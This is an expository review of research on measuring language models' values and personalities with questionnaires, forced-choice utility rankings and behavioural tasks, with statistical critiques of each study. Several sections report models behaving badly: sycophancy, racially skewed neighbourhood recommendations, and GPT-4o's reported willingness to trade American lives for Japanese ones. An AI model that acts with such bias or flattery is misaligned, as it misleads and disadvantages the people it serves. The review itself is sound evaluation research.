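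### Two audits of workplace questionnaires

The questionnaires came from an earlier audit by the same researchers. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of the 263 employees. Each model answered 68 items about work performance, engagement and organisational change. The items form 12 subscales, each meant to measure a separate trait.

The simulated answers varied much less than people's answers. For the median model, an item's standard deviation was 0.55 times the human value on the performance questionnaire and 0.47 times on the engagement questionnaire. Cronbach's alpha was nevertheless above the human value in 79% of combinations of model and subscale.

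Subscales that were distinct in people also tended to merge. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured this with a ratio that compares correlations between two subscales with correlations inside them:

ratio = mean correlation between subscales / √(mean correlation within A × mean correlation within B)

If items within each subscale correlate at 0.50 on average and items from different subscales at 0.45, the ratio of the second figure to the first is 0.90. Researchers conventionally take a ratio of 0.85 or more as a sign that two subscales are not measuring separate traits. The ratio was at least 0.85 for 67% of subscale pairs in the simulated data and for 4 of 12 pairs (33%) in the human data.

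The merging must occur because the traits are more closely linked in the simulated employees than in real ones. A model may, for example, treat someone who sounds hardworking as good at every aspect of the job, including those on which real workers differ. Less random error in the simulated answers can't explain the merging, because removing random error raises the correlations within and between subscales by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged.

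The second audit covered 47 models that generate text, including newer releases. The median model's mean inter-item correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.22 for the 263 people. The first-component share was 49% for the models and 28% for the people, and the typical subscale alpha was 0.88 for the models and 0.81 for the people. For a six-item subscale, those alphas correspond to mean inter-item correlations of about 0.55 for the models and 0.42 for the people.

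It also included 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of writing an answer. Their mean correlation was 0.28, closer to the human figure. They produce a separate set of probabilities for each item, so the higher correlations in text-generating models may come partly from those models following their earlier answers. However, the two groups of models also received differently formatted profiles, which could have contributed to the difference. The decision models were worse at reproducing which items correlate in people's answers, and 33 of the 47 text-generating models did this better than any decision model. A mean correlation close to the human figure can therefore come from the wrong pairs of items.

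The first audit also tested a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial answers from the frequencies and correlations in real data. It was fitted only to data from the 163 employees whose profiles the models hadn't received, and it scored 0.824 on a combined measure of similarity to the human sample, compared with 0.814 for the best language model. A copula has no values or opinions, so a system doesn't need them to generate data with human-like correlations.

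### Whether a narrow spread explains the correlations

A narrow spread of answers doesn't raise alphas or correlations on its own. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the models' high values to it, saying that the answers are more consistent "simply by virtue of being less variable". But if every answer moved halfway towards the average for its item, the covariance between two items would fall to a quarter of its old value, and so would the product of their standard deviations. The correlation is the covariance divided by that product, so it would stay the same, and so would alpha.

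In surveys of people, answers often correlate less strongly when respondents hold similar views. If researchers interview only moderate voters, they lose most of the real differences in outlook but keep all the misreadings and one-off opinions that weaken the correlations.

The effect depends on which part of the variance shrinks. If S is the variance that two items share and U is the variance specific to each one, then

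r = S / (S + U)

The correlation rises only if U shrinks by a larger proportion than S. The table starts from the human correlation of 0.22 and sets the total variance in people to 1. The last row combines the correlation of 0.36 with a standard deviation half as large as in people, which is roughly what the first audit found.

| Case | Shared variance | Item-specific variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
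| People | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Half the spread, everything shrinks equally | 0.055 | 0.195 | 0.22 |
| Only the shared variance halves | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Simulated people | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

In the simulated people, the shared variance is 41% of its human value and the item-specific variance is 21%. These figures are approximate because the two audits covered different sets of models and the 68 items measure several traits. But a rise from 0.22 to 0.36 requires the ratio of shared to item-specific variance to double, regardless of the total spread. So the models mostly lose the variation that makes a person's answer to one question differ from their answers to similar questions.

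An experiment with altered profiles suggests why some shared variance remains. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one field of a profile at a time, for example from manager to non-manager. This moved the simulated scores by an average of 0.49 standard deviations of the human scores, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and other employees. About a third of the employees were managers, so this difference explains roughly 5% of the variance in real scores. If the simulated scores have only half the standard deviation, a similar difference explains about 21% of their variance. A model can therefore get the differences between groups about right and still make people look too predictable, because it leaves out most of the variation within each group.

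*Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) reports a sharp fall in spread without an obvious rise in alpha. Song and Hong compared 6,245 South Korean adults with 1,300 simulated ones on 14 questions about digital skills, half about computers and half about mobile devices. They used a Rasch model, which places people and questions on the same scale and assumes that a high rating becomes more likely the further a person's skill exceeds the question's difficulty. They fixed the difficulties using the human answers and then placed the simulated people on that scale.

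The simulated people's estimated skills varied less than real people's, with a standard deviation 0.62 times as large for computers and 0.73 times as large for mobile devices. Alpha for the simulated answers was about 0.94. The human answers were also very consistent, with the first component explaining 88% of the variance for computers and 80% for mobile devices. With seven items per device, these shares imply mean correlations between items of about 0.86 and 0.77, and alphas of about 0.98 and 0.96. These figures are based on polychoric correlations, so alpha for the original four-option answers would be somewhat lower, and probably not far from 0.94.

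If the differences in skill alone had shrunk, alpha would have fallen from 0.95 to about 0.88 for computers and 0.91 for mobile devices. The item-specific variation must therefore have shrunk by nearly as much as the differences in skill. Song and Hong found direct evidence of this on 12 of the 14 items, where the simulated answers varied around the Rasch model's predictions by less than 70% of the expected amount.

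The researchers sent each question in a separate request, so the high alpha can't come from the model repeating its earlier answers. But the high alpha hid a large gap in the simulated sample. Among real people aged 60 or over with no more than a primary education, 86.3% chose the lowest rating on every computer question, while none of the simulated people did.

### Matching averages but not correlations

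Researchers often check a simulated survey by comparing its average answer to each question with the human average. Even if the averages match, the answers may not correlate in the same way. For example, when half of the respondents say yes to each of two yes/no questions, the correlation between the answers is 1 if the same people say yes to both, zero if the answers are unrelated, and −1 if everyone who says yes to the first says no to the second.

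Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers so that the totals for each item matched a human survey. On the survey about climate, veterans' care and similar topics, opinions in different issue areas were still more strongly correlated than in people, by a factor of 1.5 for one open model and 2.4 for the other.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, proposed a measure called self-correlation distance to detect such mismatches. A researcher calculates the correlation for every pair of items in the model's answers and again in the human answers, and then combines the differences:

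distance = √( Σ (model correlation − human correlation)² )

The sum covers every pair of items, and the distance is zero only if all the correlations match. Libovický tested four small models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey. He ran the whole questionnaire many times without describing any people to the models, and treated each run as a respondent. The correlations therefore show which answers tended to occur together in the same conversation.

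The average answers of one model, Mistral, were about as close to American answers as another Western country's were. But its self-correlation distance from the American data was 1.62, while the distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Across all the models, languages and countries, settings that brought the averages closer to those of people tended to make the correlations less similar to those of people.

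The distance doesn't distinguish correlations that are too strong from correlations between the wrong items. Libovický reports the overall size of each table of correlations, which was 2.80 for Mistral and about 1.66 for people. If these figures are on the same scale as the distances, Mistral's distance could not have been below 2.80 − 1.66 = 1.14, even if the right items had been correlated. Llama 3's table had a size of 1.70, almost the same as for people, and its distance was 1.29. Libovický describes Llama's answers as structurally closer to the human ones, but nearly all of its distance comes from a different pattern of correlations. Mistral may have reproduced the human pattern better but made the correlations too strong.

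The number of runs also affects the comparison. Libovický recommends dozens of runs per model, but with 50 runs, correlations between unrelated answers scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.02 for the 2,596 Americans in the survey. Chance could therefore account for some of the distance between a model and a country, though it hardly affects distances between countries. Bang and colleagues handle this better by comparing two human samples of the same size as the simulated one, which shows how much error even a perfect simulation would have.

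Reporting the size and pattern of the correlations separately also helps. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of models adapted to represent demographic groups, reports both the typical difference between the models' correlations and the corresponding human ones, and how closely the two sets follow the same pattern, measured by the correlation between them. Doubling every correlation would increase the first figure but leave the second unchanged. The study compares the models with shuffled data that keep each item's averages but remove the correlations between items, and with the agreement between two halves of the human survey.

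### How the description changes the result

A short instruction can change whether a model's answers have a human-like structure. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested this with a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 basic values. In people, these values form a circle in which neighbours, such as independence and the pursuit of novelty, tend to go together, while opposites, such as independence and conformity, conflict. The researchers compared the answers of six models with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The models are now old. One was a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the others came out between December 2023 and July 2024.

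Each model answered the questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. Standard prompting didn't produce human-like correlations between values. Prompting the model to answer as someone who holds a particular value, such as protecting nature or obeying rules, brought the correlations much closer to the human ones.

The basic prompt didn't describe a person, so runs differed only because of random sampling. The value-based prompt varied the values that the questionnaire measures. Its success shows that a model told to value obedience also rates related values higher and opposing values lower, so the model had learned how people's values relate to one another. This result doesn't show which values the model would favour without the instruction.

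The mean inter-item correlation is useless for this comparison if researchers first subtract each respondent's average rating, as is common in research on values. The 19 value scores then add up to zero for every respondent. If all the scores have the same variance, their mean correlation must be −1/18, or about −0.06, whether the values form a circle or have no structure at all. Researchers therefore have to check whether the values expected to correlate with each other do so.

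Bang and colleagues found that the amount of randomness in the answers also has a large effect. The next table shows Qwen's results on one survey, adjusted to match the totals within each party. Reliability is relative to that of real people who answered twice, ten days apart.

| Simulated people | Reliability (people = 1) | Correlation between issue areas (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic description, more randomness | 0.34 | 0.86 |
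| Basic description | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Basic description, less randomness | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| Detailed description, less randomness | 0.95 | 1.10 |

With the same model and the same basic description, constraint rose from below the human level to well above it as randomness decreased. A simulation can therefore show a realistic correlation between issues even when its underlying links are too strong and its answers too erratic. On this survey, real people switched sides on 8.1% of items between the two interviews, compared with 15–18% for simulated people that the researchers had tuned to balance realistic correlations against reliability.

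The detailed descriptions added an interest in politics, priorities among six values and, for many of the simulated people, lasting disagreements with their own party on particular issues. Bang and colleagues assigned these details at random, without using any individual's real answers. The details brought constraint close to the human level while keeping the answers stable. Irrelevant details such as hobbies helped much less.

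The researchers also left the extra details out of the prompt and instead used them to shift the model's answers numerically. For Qwen, this produced most of the improvement, so the more realistic structure came largely from the random details they assigned. For Gemma, it produced almost none, and the correlations improved only when the description given to the model included the details.

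## Forced choices between outcomes

Researchers can ask a single model to choose between pairs of outcomes and check whether one ranking explains its choices, instead of correlating answers to attitude questions. Which outcomes they include still matters, mainly because some are much further apart in value than others.

### One ranking for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. Some are about the model, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others are about the wider world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The researchers asked each of 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

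A model that always picks the first option chooses each outcome half the time across both orders, and the researchers treat this as indifference. For example, GPT-4o always picked the first option when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000 or cut it to $1,000, its choice depended on the amount rather than the order.

They then fitted a utility model, in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ² that describes how much its utility fluctuates between choices:

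P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ converts the gap between two outcomes into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one standard deviation gives 84%, and a gap of two gives 98%.

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utilities to a model's choices on 8,965 of these pairs and checked how often those utilities predicted the model's usual choice on other pairs. The accuracy was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random.

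They also looked for cycles in random sets of three outcomes. Choices among three outcomes can follow eight patterns, two of which are cycles, so a respondent who flips a coin for every pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The researchers report a rate below 1% for the largest models. (For GPT-4o they give a log probability of −1.61, which would be about 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10.)

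Both results improved with scale, measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation between a model's MMLU score and the accuracy of its fitted utilities was 0.76. Some of this improvement probably reflects weaker position bias. Smaller models more often picked the same letter when the two options were swapped, and no ranking of outcomes can predict such choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

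### Most pairs are easy

Two outcomes drawn at random from a ranking of 500 are about 167 places apart on average, and only about 4% of pairs are within ten places of each other. When fitting the utilities, the researchers favoured pairs that seemed close, because those are the most informative. But they measured accuracy on random pairs, so the 92.0% mostly reflects easy comparisons, such as an asteroid impact against a kayak.

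The cycle test depends on spacing too. Suppose a respondent ranks outcome 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, with equal gaps, but each choice includes some random error. If p₁₂ is the probability of choosing 1 over 2, and so on, then

P(cycle) = p₁₂ × p₂₃ × (1 − p₁₃) + (1 − p₁₂) × (1 − p₂₃) × p₁₃

The table gives the result for different gaps, using the utility model with the same amount of error throughout.

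| Chance of choosing the better of two neighbours | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 55% | 24% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 85% | 3.6% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

The respondent has a definite ranking in every row. It produces almost as many cycles as coin flips would when the outcomes are closely spaced, and almost none when they are widely spaced. A low cycle rate is therefore good evidence that a model isn't answering at random, but it doesn't show that the model can consistently rank similar outcomes.

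Widely spaced outcomes also make the ranking look robust. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long software tasks. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly in the two models they tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But such correlations depend on how much the real utilities vary. If the real utilities have a variance of 1 across outcomes and each version adds its own noise with a variance of 0.05, the correlation between two versions is 0.95. For similar outcomes whose real utilities have a variance of only 0.05, the same amount of noise would lower the correlation to 0.50.

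Correlations between models have the same weakness. The researchers found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggested overlapping training data as the cause. But two models' utilities will correlate strongly if the models agree on which outcomes are very bad or very good, even if they disagree about most close comparisons.

### Seven versions of the same outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested closer comparisons. They took outcomes from the same collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by varying one property. The original and its six variants form a "ladder" of seven steps.

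MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides from the lab that ran the study, gives one ladder in full. Every step describes a person's feelings over ten minutes:

| Step | What the person feels |
|---|---|
| 7 | Happiness more intense than ever before, with laughter or tears |
| 6 | Happiness equal to the happiest moment of their life |
| 5 | Notably strong happiness |
| 4 (original) | Happiness |
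| 3 | Mild, low-key happiness |
| 2 | Slight pleasantness |
| 1 | A faint flicker of contentment |

The researchers started with 146 ladders and kept 100 after an audit by another model, GPT-5.5. A ladder stayed in the set only if GPT-5.5 put its steps in exactly the intended order and preferred the better step in at least 95% of direct comparisons. A third check tested whether each step changed only the intended property. Nine ladders passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. An inconclusive result did not disqualify a ladder, so at least 91 of the final 100 have no clear result on this check.

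When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The rate is high partly because the audit had already removed the ladders that were difficult for GPT-5.5.

For the main test, Ajayi and colleagues compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives from the original collection, with ten trials in each order. This gave each model 3,000 curves, each showing how often each of seven successive steps was chosen over one alternative. A curve passed if it never fell from one step to the next. On average, 59.5% of curves passed.

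### When a reversal implies a cycle

One of the fixed alternatives was saving an alligator from death. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between this and steps of the happiness ladder, it picked step 4 less often than step 3, and step 7 less often than step 6.

To see how this can produce a cycle, suppose that the model chose step 3 over the alligator in 12 of 20 trials, but step 4 in only 8 of 20. (These numbers are invented.) It therefore usually prefers step 3 to the alligator and the alligator to step 4. If it also prefers step 4 to step 3 in a direct comparison, the three preferences form a cycle:

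step 4 > step 3 > alligator > step 4

No utilities can represent these choices, because the utility of step 4 would have to be higher than itself.

A fall from 18 trials to 14 would also fail the test, but it wouldn't form a cycle because both steps would still beat the alligator. The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used allows such falls. For example, the alligator could have an average utility of 0, step 3 an average of 1.0 and step 4 an average of 1.2. If the standard deviations are 0.5 for the alligator and step 3 but 1.5 for step 4, step 3 will beat the alligator 92% of the time and step 4 only 78%, because step 4's utility varies more.

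The share of curves that imply a cycle is therefore probably lower than the 40.5% that failed. Ajayi and colleagues define a measure that comes closer to counting cycles, based on how often a curve clearly crosses the halfway mark, but they report no results for it. They say that win rates were mostly near 0 or 1, so many of the falls probably crossed the halfway mark.

### Results by model and reasoning setting

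The next table shows the percentage of curves that passed. With reasoning on, models worked through the question before answering.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | not tested |
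| Mistral Small | not tested | 59.8% |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | not tested |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | not tested |

Five of the six models tested with and without reasoning did better with it, but the large gains were all in the GPT-5.4 family. The sixth, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, did worse.

Larger models didn't consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, and the small Llama model beat it too. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence emerges with scale. However, they note that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

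When models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, by contrast, coherence rose with size in the GPT-5.4 family. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano answered every question correctly on 24 of the 100 ladders, Mini on 56 and the full model on 70. With reasoning, the figures were 64, 79 and 85. However, GPT-5.5 chose the ladders, and the models most closely related to it may share its judgements.

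The base model's 10.1% may not be comparable with the rest. The researchers inferred its preferences from the probabilities it assigned to the answers, and if the resulting win rates were finely graded, even a tiny dip would make a curve fail. MINT takes the contrast with GLM-4.5 Hybrid as strong support for the idea that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters, but the difference in scoring weakens that inference.

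Results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on life and species and 43% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models do worse on subjects where their training text contains real moral disagreement. But the religion figure comes from one ladder and the life-and-species figure from four, so the gap could easily be due to the particular outcomes in those ladders.

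### Whether the criterion is too strict

One objection is that chance alone could make a curve dip somewhere over seven steps. If a model's true win rates rose evenly from 35% to 65%, with 20 independent trials per step, each step would have about a 32% chance of scoring below the previous one. Fewer than a third of such curves would pass.

Sampling error probably explains few of the actual failures, because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer every time. Ten trials in the same order therefore produce nearly identical answers, so the 20 trials per step provide little more information than two trials, one in each order.

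Wording is a more likely cause. Each step has only one wording, so repeating the question can't average out the model's reaction to a particular phrase. In the happiness ladder, step 4 is a plain seven-word sentence from the original collection, while Opus 4.6 wrote the longer, more vivid descriptions around it. This difference could have contributed to the fall between steps 3 and 4. Whether a reaction to wording counts as incoherence depends on what the measurement is for. A developer who wants to predict a model's choices has to account for it, but someone looking for an underlying ranking would average over several wordings of each step.

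Models did much better on the study's more tolerant measures. One finds the closest curve that moves in only one direction and calculates how much of the variation in win rates that curve captures. The average was 0.932. The paper's example of a failure, in which the win rate rises steadily except for a dip from 0.50 to 0.48, would score 0.9996 on this measure. A curve of 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 1, 1, 1, where the model's answer changed in one order at one step, would score about 0.92.

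A second measure tests whether higher steps help predict choices that the researchers held back. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect discrimination between the two choices. The average was 0.918, compared with 0.664 when the researchers shuffled the step labels. Models responded to the varied property, even if they didn't keep every step in order.

The paper also defines measures of whether a curve's dips are larger than chance would produce, but gives no results for them. Those results would address the objection about sampling error more directly, although near-identical trials would cause too many dips to be counted as real.

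The strict test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. If an alternative beats all seven steps, the curve is flat and the model passes without distinguishing between them. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of curves never fell, but only 58.0% showed a statistically significant upward trend. At least 22% of its curves passed without clear evidence that the model preferred higher steps. Choosing 30 alternatives closer in value to the ladders would probably have produced fewer flat curves and more failures.

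### Separating the items from the criterion

The contrast between 97.3% and 59.5% exaggerates the difference between the two tasks. The first is a percentage of individual answers, while the second is a percentage of whole curves, which fail after one mistake. Under the same all-or-nothing standard, 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting answered all 42 direct questions correctly on 817 of 1,500 ladders (54%) and passed 62.8% of the curves.

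These two figures still measure different abilities. With reasoning, Nemotron got everything right on only 20 ladders but passed 74.0% of curves, while GPT-5.4 got everything right on 85 ladders and passed 58.6% of curves. In a direct comparison, the model is shown both descriptions and can detect that one is a stronger version of the other. When it compares each step with an alligator, it has to estimate that step's value without being shown the neighbouring steps, which is harder.

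The two studies used different criteria as well as different items. If GPT-4o's fitted utilities predict 92% of its choices and the errors are independent, the utilities would predict all 21 pairwise choices among seven random outcomes only about 17% of the time. A standard that requires all 21 predictions to be right would therefore make GPT-4o look incoherent even with widely spaced outcomes. The ladders, in turn, look fairly coherent when judged by how well choices can be predicted. Applying the same criteria to both sets of items would show how much of the disagreement comes from spacing.

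Some of the most striking claims in *Utility Engineering* depend on the spacing between utilities. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted the curve U = a × ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives from each country. If two countries have the same a, a ratio of ten to one corresponds to a utility gap of a × ln(10). With a hypothetical a of 0.2, that gap is only 0.46 on a scale from about −3 to 3, so a small error in the utilities could change the ratio greatly. The researchers also left out groups whose utilities didn't fit the curve well, so some of the most erratic results don't appear.

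### Spacing in attitude questionnaires

The choice between easy and difficult comparisons also affects correlation studies. If a question offers a total ban on abortion or no restrictions, even a weak general outlook can produce a stable answer because the options are far apart. If the options are limits at 18 and 20 weeks, the wording may matter more than the outlook. Answers to questions with widely separated options will usually correlate more strongly with answers on other issues. A study that uses only such questions can therefore overstate how far a model's outlook determines its positions on detailed policy.

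A strict criterion that requires every pair of items to correlate positively can cause the opposite error, rejecting a set whose items are all related. Suppose ten items all have true correlations of 0.20 with each other, and a researcher tests 56 models. Each of the 45 observed correlations has about a 6% chance of being negative. If the errors were independent, all 45 would be positive only about 6% of the time. A researcher using this criterion would usually reject the set.

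## Tests against behaviour and retraining

If a model's questionnaire answers follow from values, the same values should affect the advice it gives and the letters it writes, and changing one of its attitudes should change related ones. Researchers have tested both predictions, but tests of behaviour also consist of items, so the choice of items still matters.

### Items built from real requests

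Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built the value items in *Value Portrait* from the kinds of questions people really ask. They took 104 queries from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum and a newspaper advice column, and had GPT-4o write five different replies to each. They then had 681 people rate how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each of the 520 replies. The raters also completed a standard questionnaire on ten basic values and a short personality inventory. A reply became an item for tradition, for example, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the raters' tradition scores.

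This method doesn't rely on anyone's impression of which value a text expresses. Such impressions are often wrong. When the researchers tested samples from two earlier datasets in a similar way, only 5% of items in one and 10% in the other matched their labels.

A correlation of 0.3 is low, though, and some of the links probably arose by chance. With 46 raters, about 2% of unrelated combinations of reply and value will reach +0.3 by chance. Checking 520 replies against ten values gives 5,200 combinations, so we would expect roughly 100 to reach the threshold by chance. Only 286 reached it in total, so about a third of the value labels could be wrong.

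### Recognising what an item measures

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used these items to compare eight open models' questionnaire answers with a measure closer to their behaviour, the probability each model assigned to each reply. A model that values tradition should assign relatively high probabilities to the replies that traditional people identify with.

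Two standard value questionnaires gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. A ranking based on reply probabilities correlated with the two questionnaires at only 0.31 and 0.28. For personality traits, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other and at 0.26 and 0.11 with the reply probabilities.

The consistency within each value also disappeared in the reply probabilities. On a 40-item questionnaire, the value an item was meant to measure explained 53% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For the reply probabilities, the figure was about 4% with either real or shuffled labels.

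Song and colleagues suspected that models answer questionnaires consistently because they recognise what the items measure. A questionnaire item about having "a forgiving nature" almost names agreeableness, while a Value Portrait item for the same trait concerns whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. They asked seven of the models whether each item measured a given value or trait, and scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every correct match and reports no false ones. The average F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 across the four questionnaires and was 0.09 for the Value Portrait replies.

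They then rewrote 84 questionnaire items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation explained by the intended trait fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. On the value questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, but it fell in only five of the eight models.

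This is fairly good evidence that recognition contributes to consistency, at least for personality. However, the new items are narrower. A talkative person may still stop when everyone else does, so the rewritten item could be a weaker measure of talkativeness. Giving both versions to people would show how much of the fall in consistency comes from weaker items.

Training models to follow instructions seems to strengthen the effect of recognition. In four pairs of models, the share of variation explained on the original value items rose from 42% before this training to 61% after it, but stayed at about 45% on the rewritten items.

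The lack of structure in the reply probabilities is harder to interpret. Wrong labels would make the replies look less recognisable and less consistent, and weak items would lower the consistency further. Length also adds noise, because each extra word lowers a reply's total probability, though dividing by length did not remove the disagreement between the rankings. Song and colleagues addressed part of this problem by scoring the replies with average ratings from people whose answers hadn't determined the labels. The value labels then explained 8.4% of the variation, compared with 2.3% by chance, so they contain some real information that the models' probabilities didn't reflect. But averaging over many people also removes noise that remains in a single model's probabilities.

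The same replies look much more consistent when models rate them. Han and colleagues asked 44 models how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, and found Cronbach's alphas between 0.76 and 0.96. Response bias could explain these figures, since a high rating counts in favour of the value on every item. Obvious wording can't explain them, because models hardly recognise what the replies measure.

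### Attitude tests and real tasks

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and moral values with their behaviour in related tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotypically gendered words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and the researchers measured how much better off the neighbourhoods suggested to white users were than those suggested to Black users. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

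The tests correlated with each other as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (0.47), and respect for authority correlated with the belief that women need men's protection (0.43). Concern for fairness correlated with less hostility towards women (−0.37). A shared habit of choosing high answers might help explain the first two correlations, but it would tend to make the third less negative. With 17 models, a correlation has to be about 0.48 in size to be statistically significant, and none of the three is that large. Several of the models come from the same family, so they provide less independent evidence than 17 unrelated models would.

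Test scores didn't predict behaviour on the tasks. The correlations were weak or negative for every attitude, and for sexism and racism they ranged from weakly to strongly negative. Random error in the tests or tasks could hide a positive relationship, but it wouldn't make it strongly negative.

One possible reason is that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. Differences in ability could also contribute. Within a family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test but treat white and Black users more differently. A small model may seem fair because it knows too little about Chicago's neighbourhoods to easily steer one group towards the richer ones. Researchers could check this by asking each model which neighbourhoods are better off.

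### Self-reports in separate conversations

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that the link between self-report and behaviour depends on both the items and the conversation. They gave 11 models one questionnaire on broad personality traits and another on attitudes and intentions towards a specific action, such as turning over cards carefully in a game. In people, broad traits rarely correlate with specific behaviour above 0.20, while intentions to perform a specific action correlate with that action at about 0.47.

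The researchers ran each model 54 times on each task, varying the temperature, random seed, system prompt and version of the questionnaire. They then correlated self-reports with behaviour across each model's runs. This shows whether a model behaves differently when it describes itself differently, which the 17-model comparison does not show.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the broad traits predicted almost nothing. The specific items did much better, as the table shows. (It gives intention for every task except honesty, where the items measured attitude.)

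| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The correlation mostly held for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. It was negative throughout for implicit bias, so runs with a stronger stated intention to avoid bias produced more stereotyped responses. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

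The researchers also tested whether each measure stayed stable when they moved the questionnaire to another conversation. Self-reports about sycophancy were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59, but sycophantic behaviour wasn't (−0.02), and in several models it nearly reversed. This suggests that answering the questionnaire changed how the model behaved next. No questionnaire can predict behaviour that doesn't repeat, so the failure to predict it here isn't evidence of bad items.

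Honest behaviour had a stability of 0.45, so it was stable enough that a questionnaire could partly predict it. Kocielnik and colleagues call this result provisional because the two versions of the honesty questionnaire weren't opposites and they couldn't run one of their checks. Their study also weakens the general conclusion that self-reports fail to predict behaviour. Some earlier questionnaires may have failed because they were too broad.

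### Retraining on economics

Correlations between runs or models can't show whether one attitude depends on another. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tested this more directly by retraining GPT-4.1 on economics and measuring its views on other subjects. The researchers wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 questions, such as what determines the best tax base. The answers were dry and academic, and keyword filters and manual review kept them on topic.

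The researchers measured the effect of retraining in three ways. First, GPT-4.1 scored the political lean of free-text answers on ten other topics from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Second, because a judge may be biased, the researchers had the retrained models choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions. Third, they used 1,506 questions from American opinion polls to calculate how much closer each model's answers were to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. Before retraining, this difference was +0.047.

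| Measure | Right-leaning training | Balanced training | Left-leaning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on ten other topics | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Left-leaning choices | 23% | 60% | 84% |
| Closeness to Democrats minus closeness to Republicans | +0.008 | +0.034 | +0.072 |

All three measures put the models in the expected order. The shifts on new economics questions were −0.26 and +0.24, and those on other topics were nearly 80% as large. The shift on criminal justice was −0.32 after right-leaning training, although the training answers didn't discuss that topic.

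The balanced version also moved the model slightly to the right. Compared with balanced training, the right-leaning answers caused a shift of about −0.15 and the left-leaning ones about +0.25. Without this control, the researchers would have overstated the effect of right-leaning content and understated that of left-leaning content.

They also used 46 questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The judge's ratings of the answers' political lean barely changed, so the judge wasn't just treating an academic tone as conservative.

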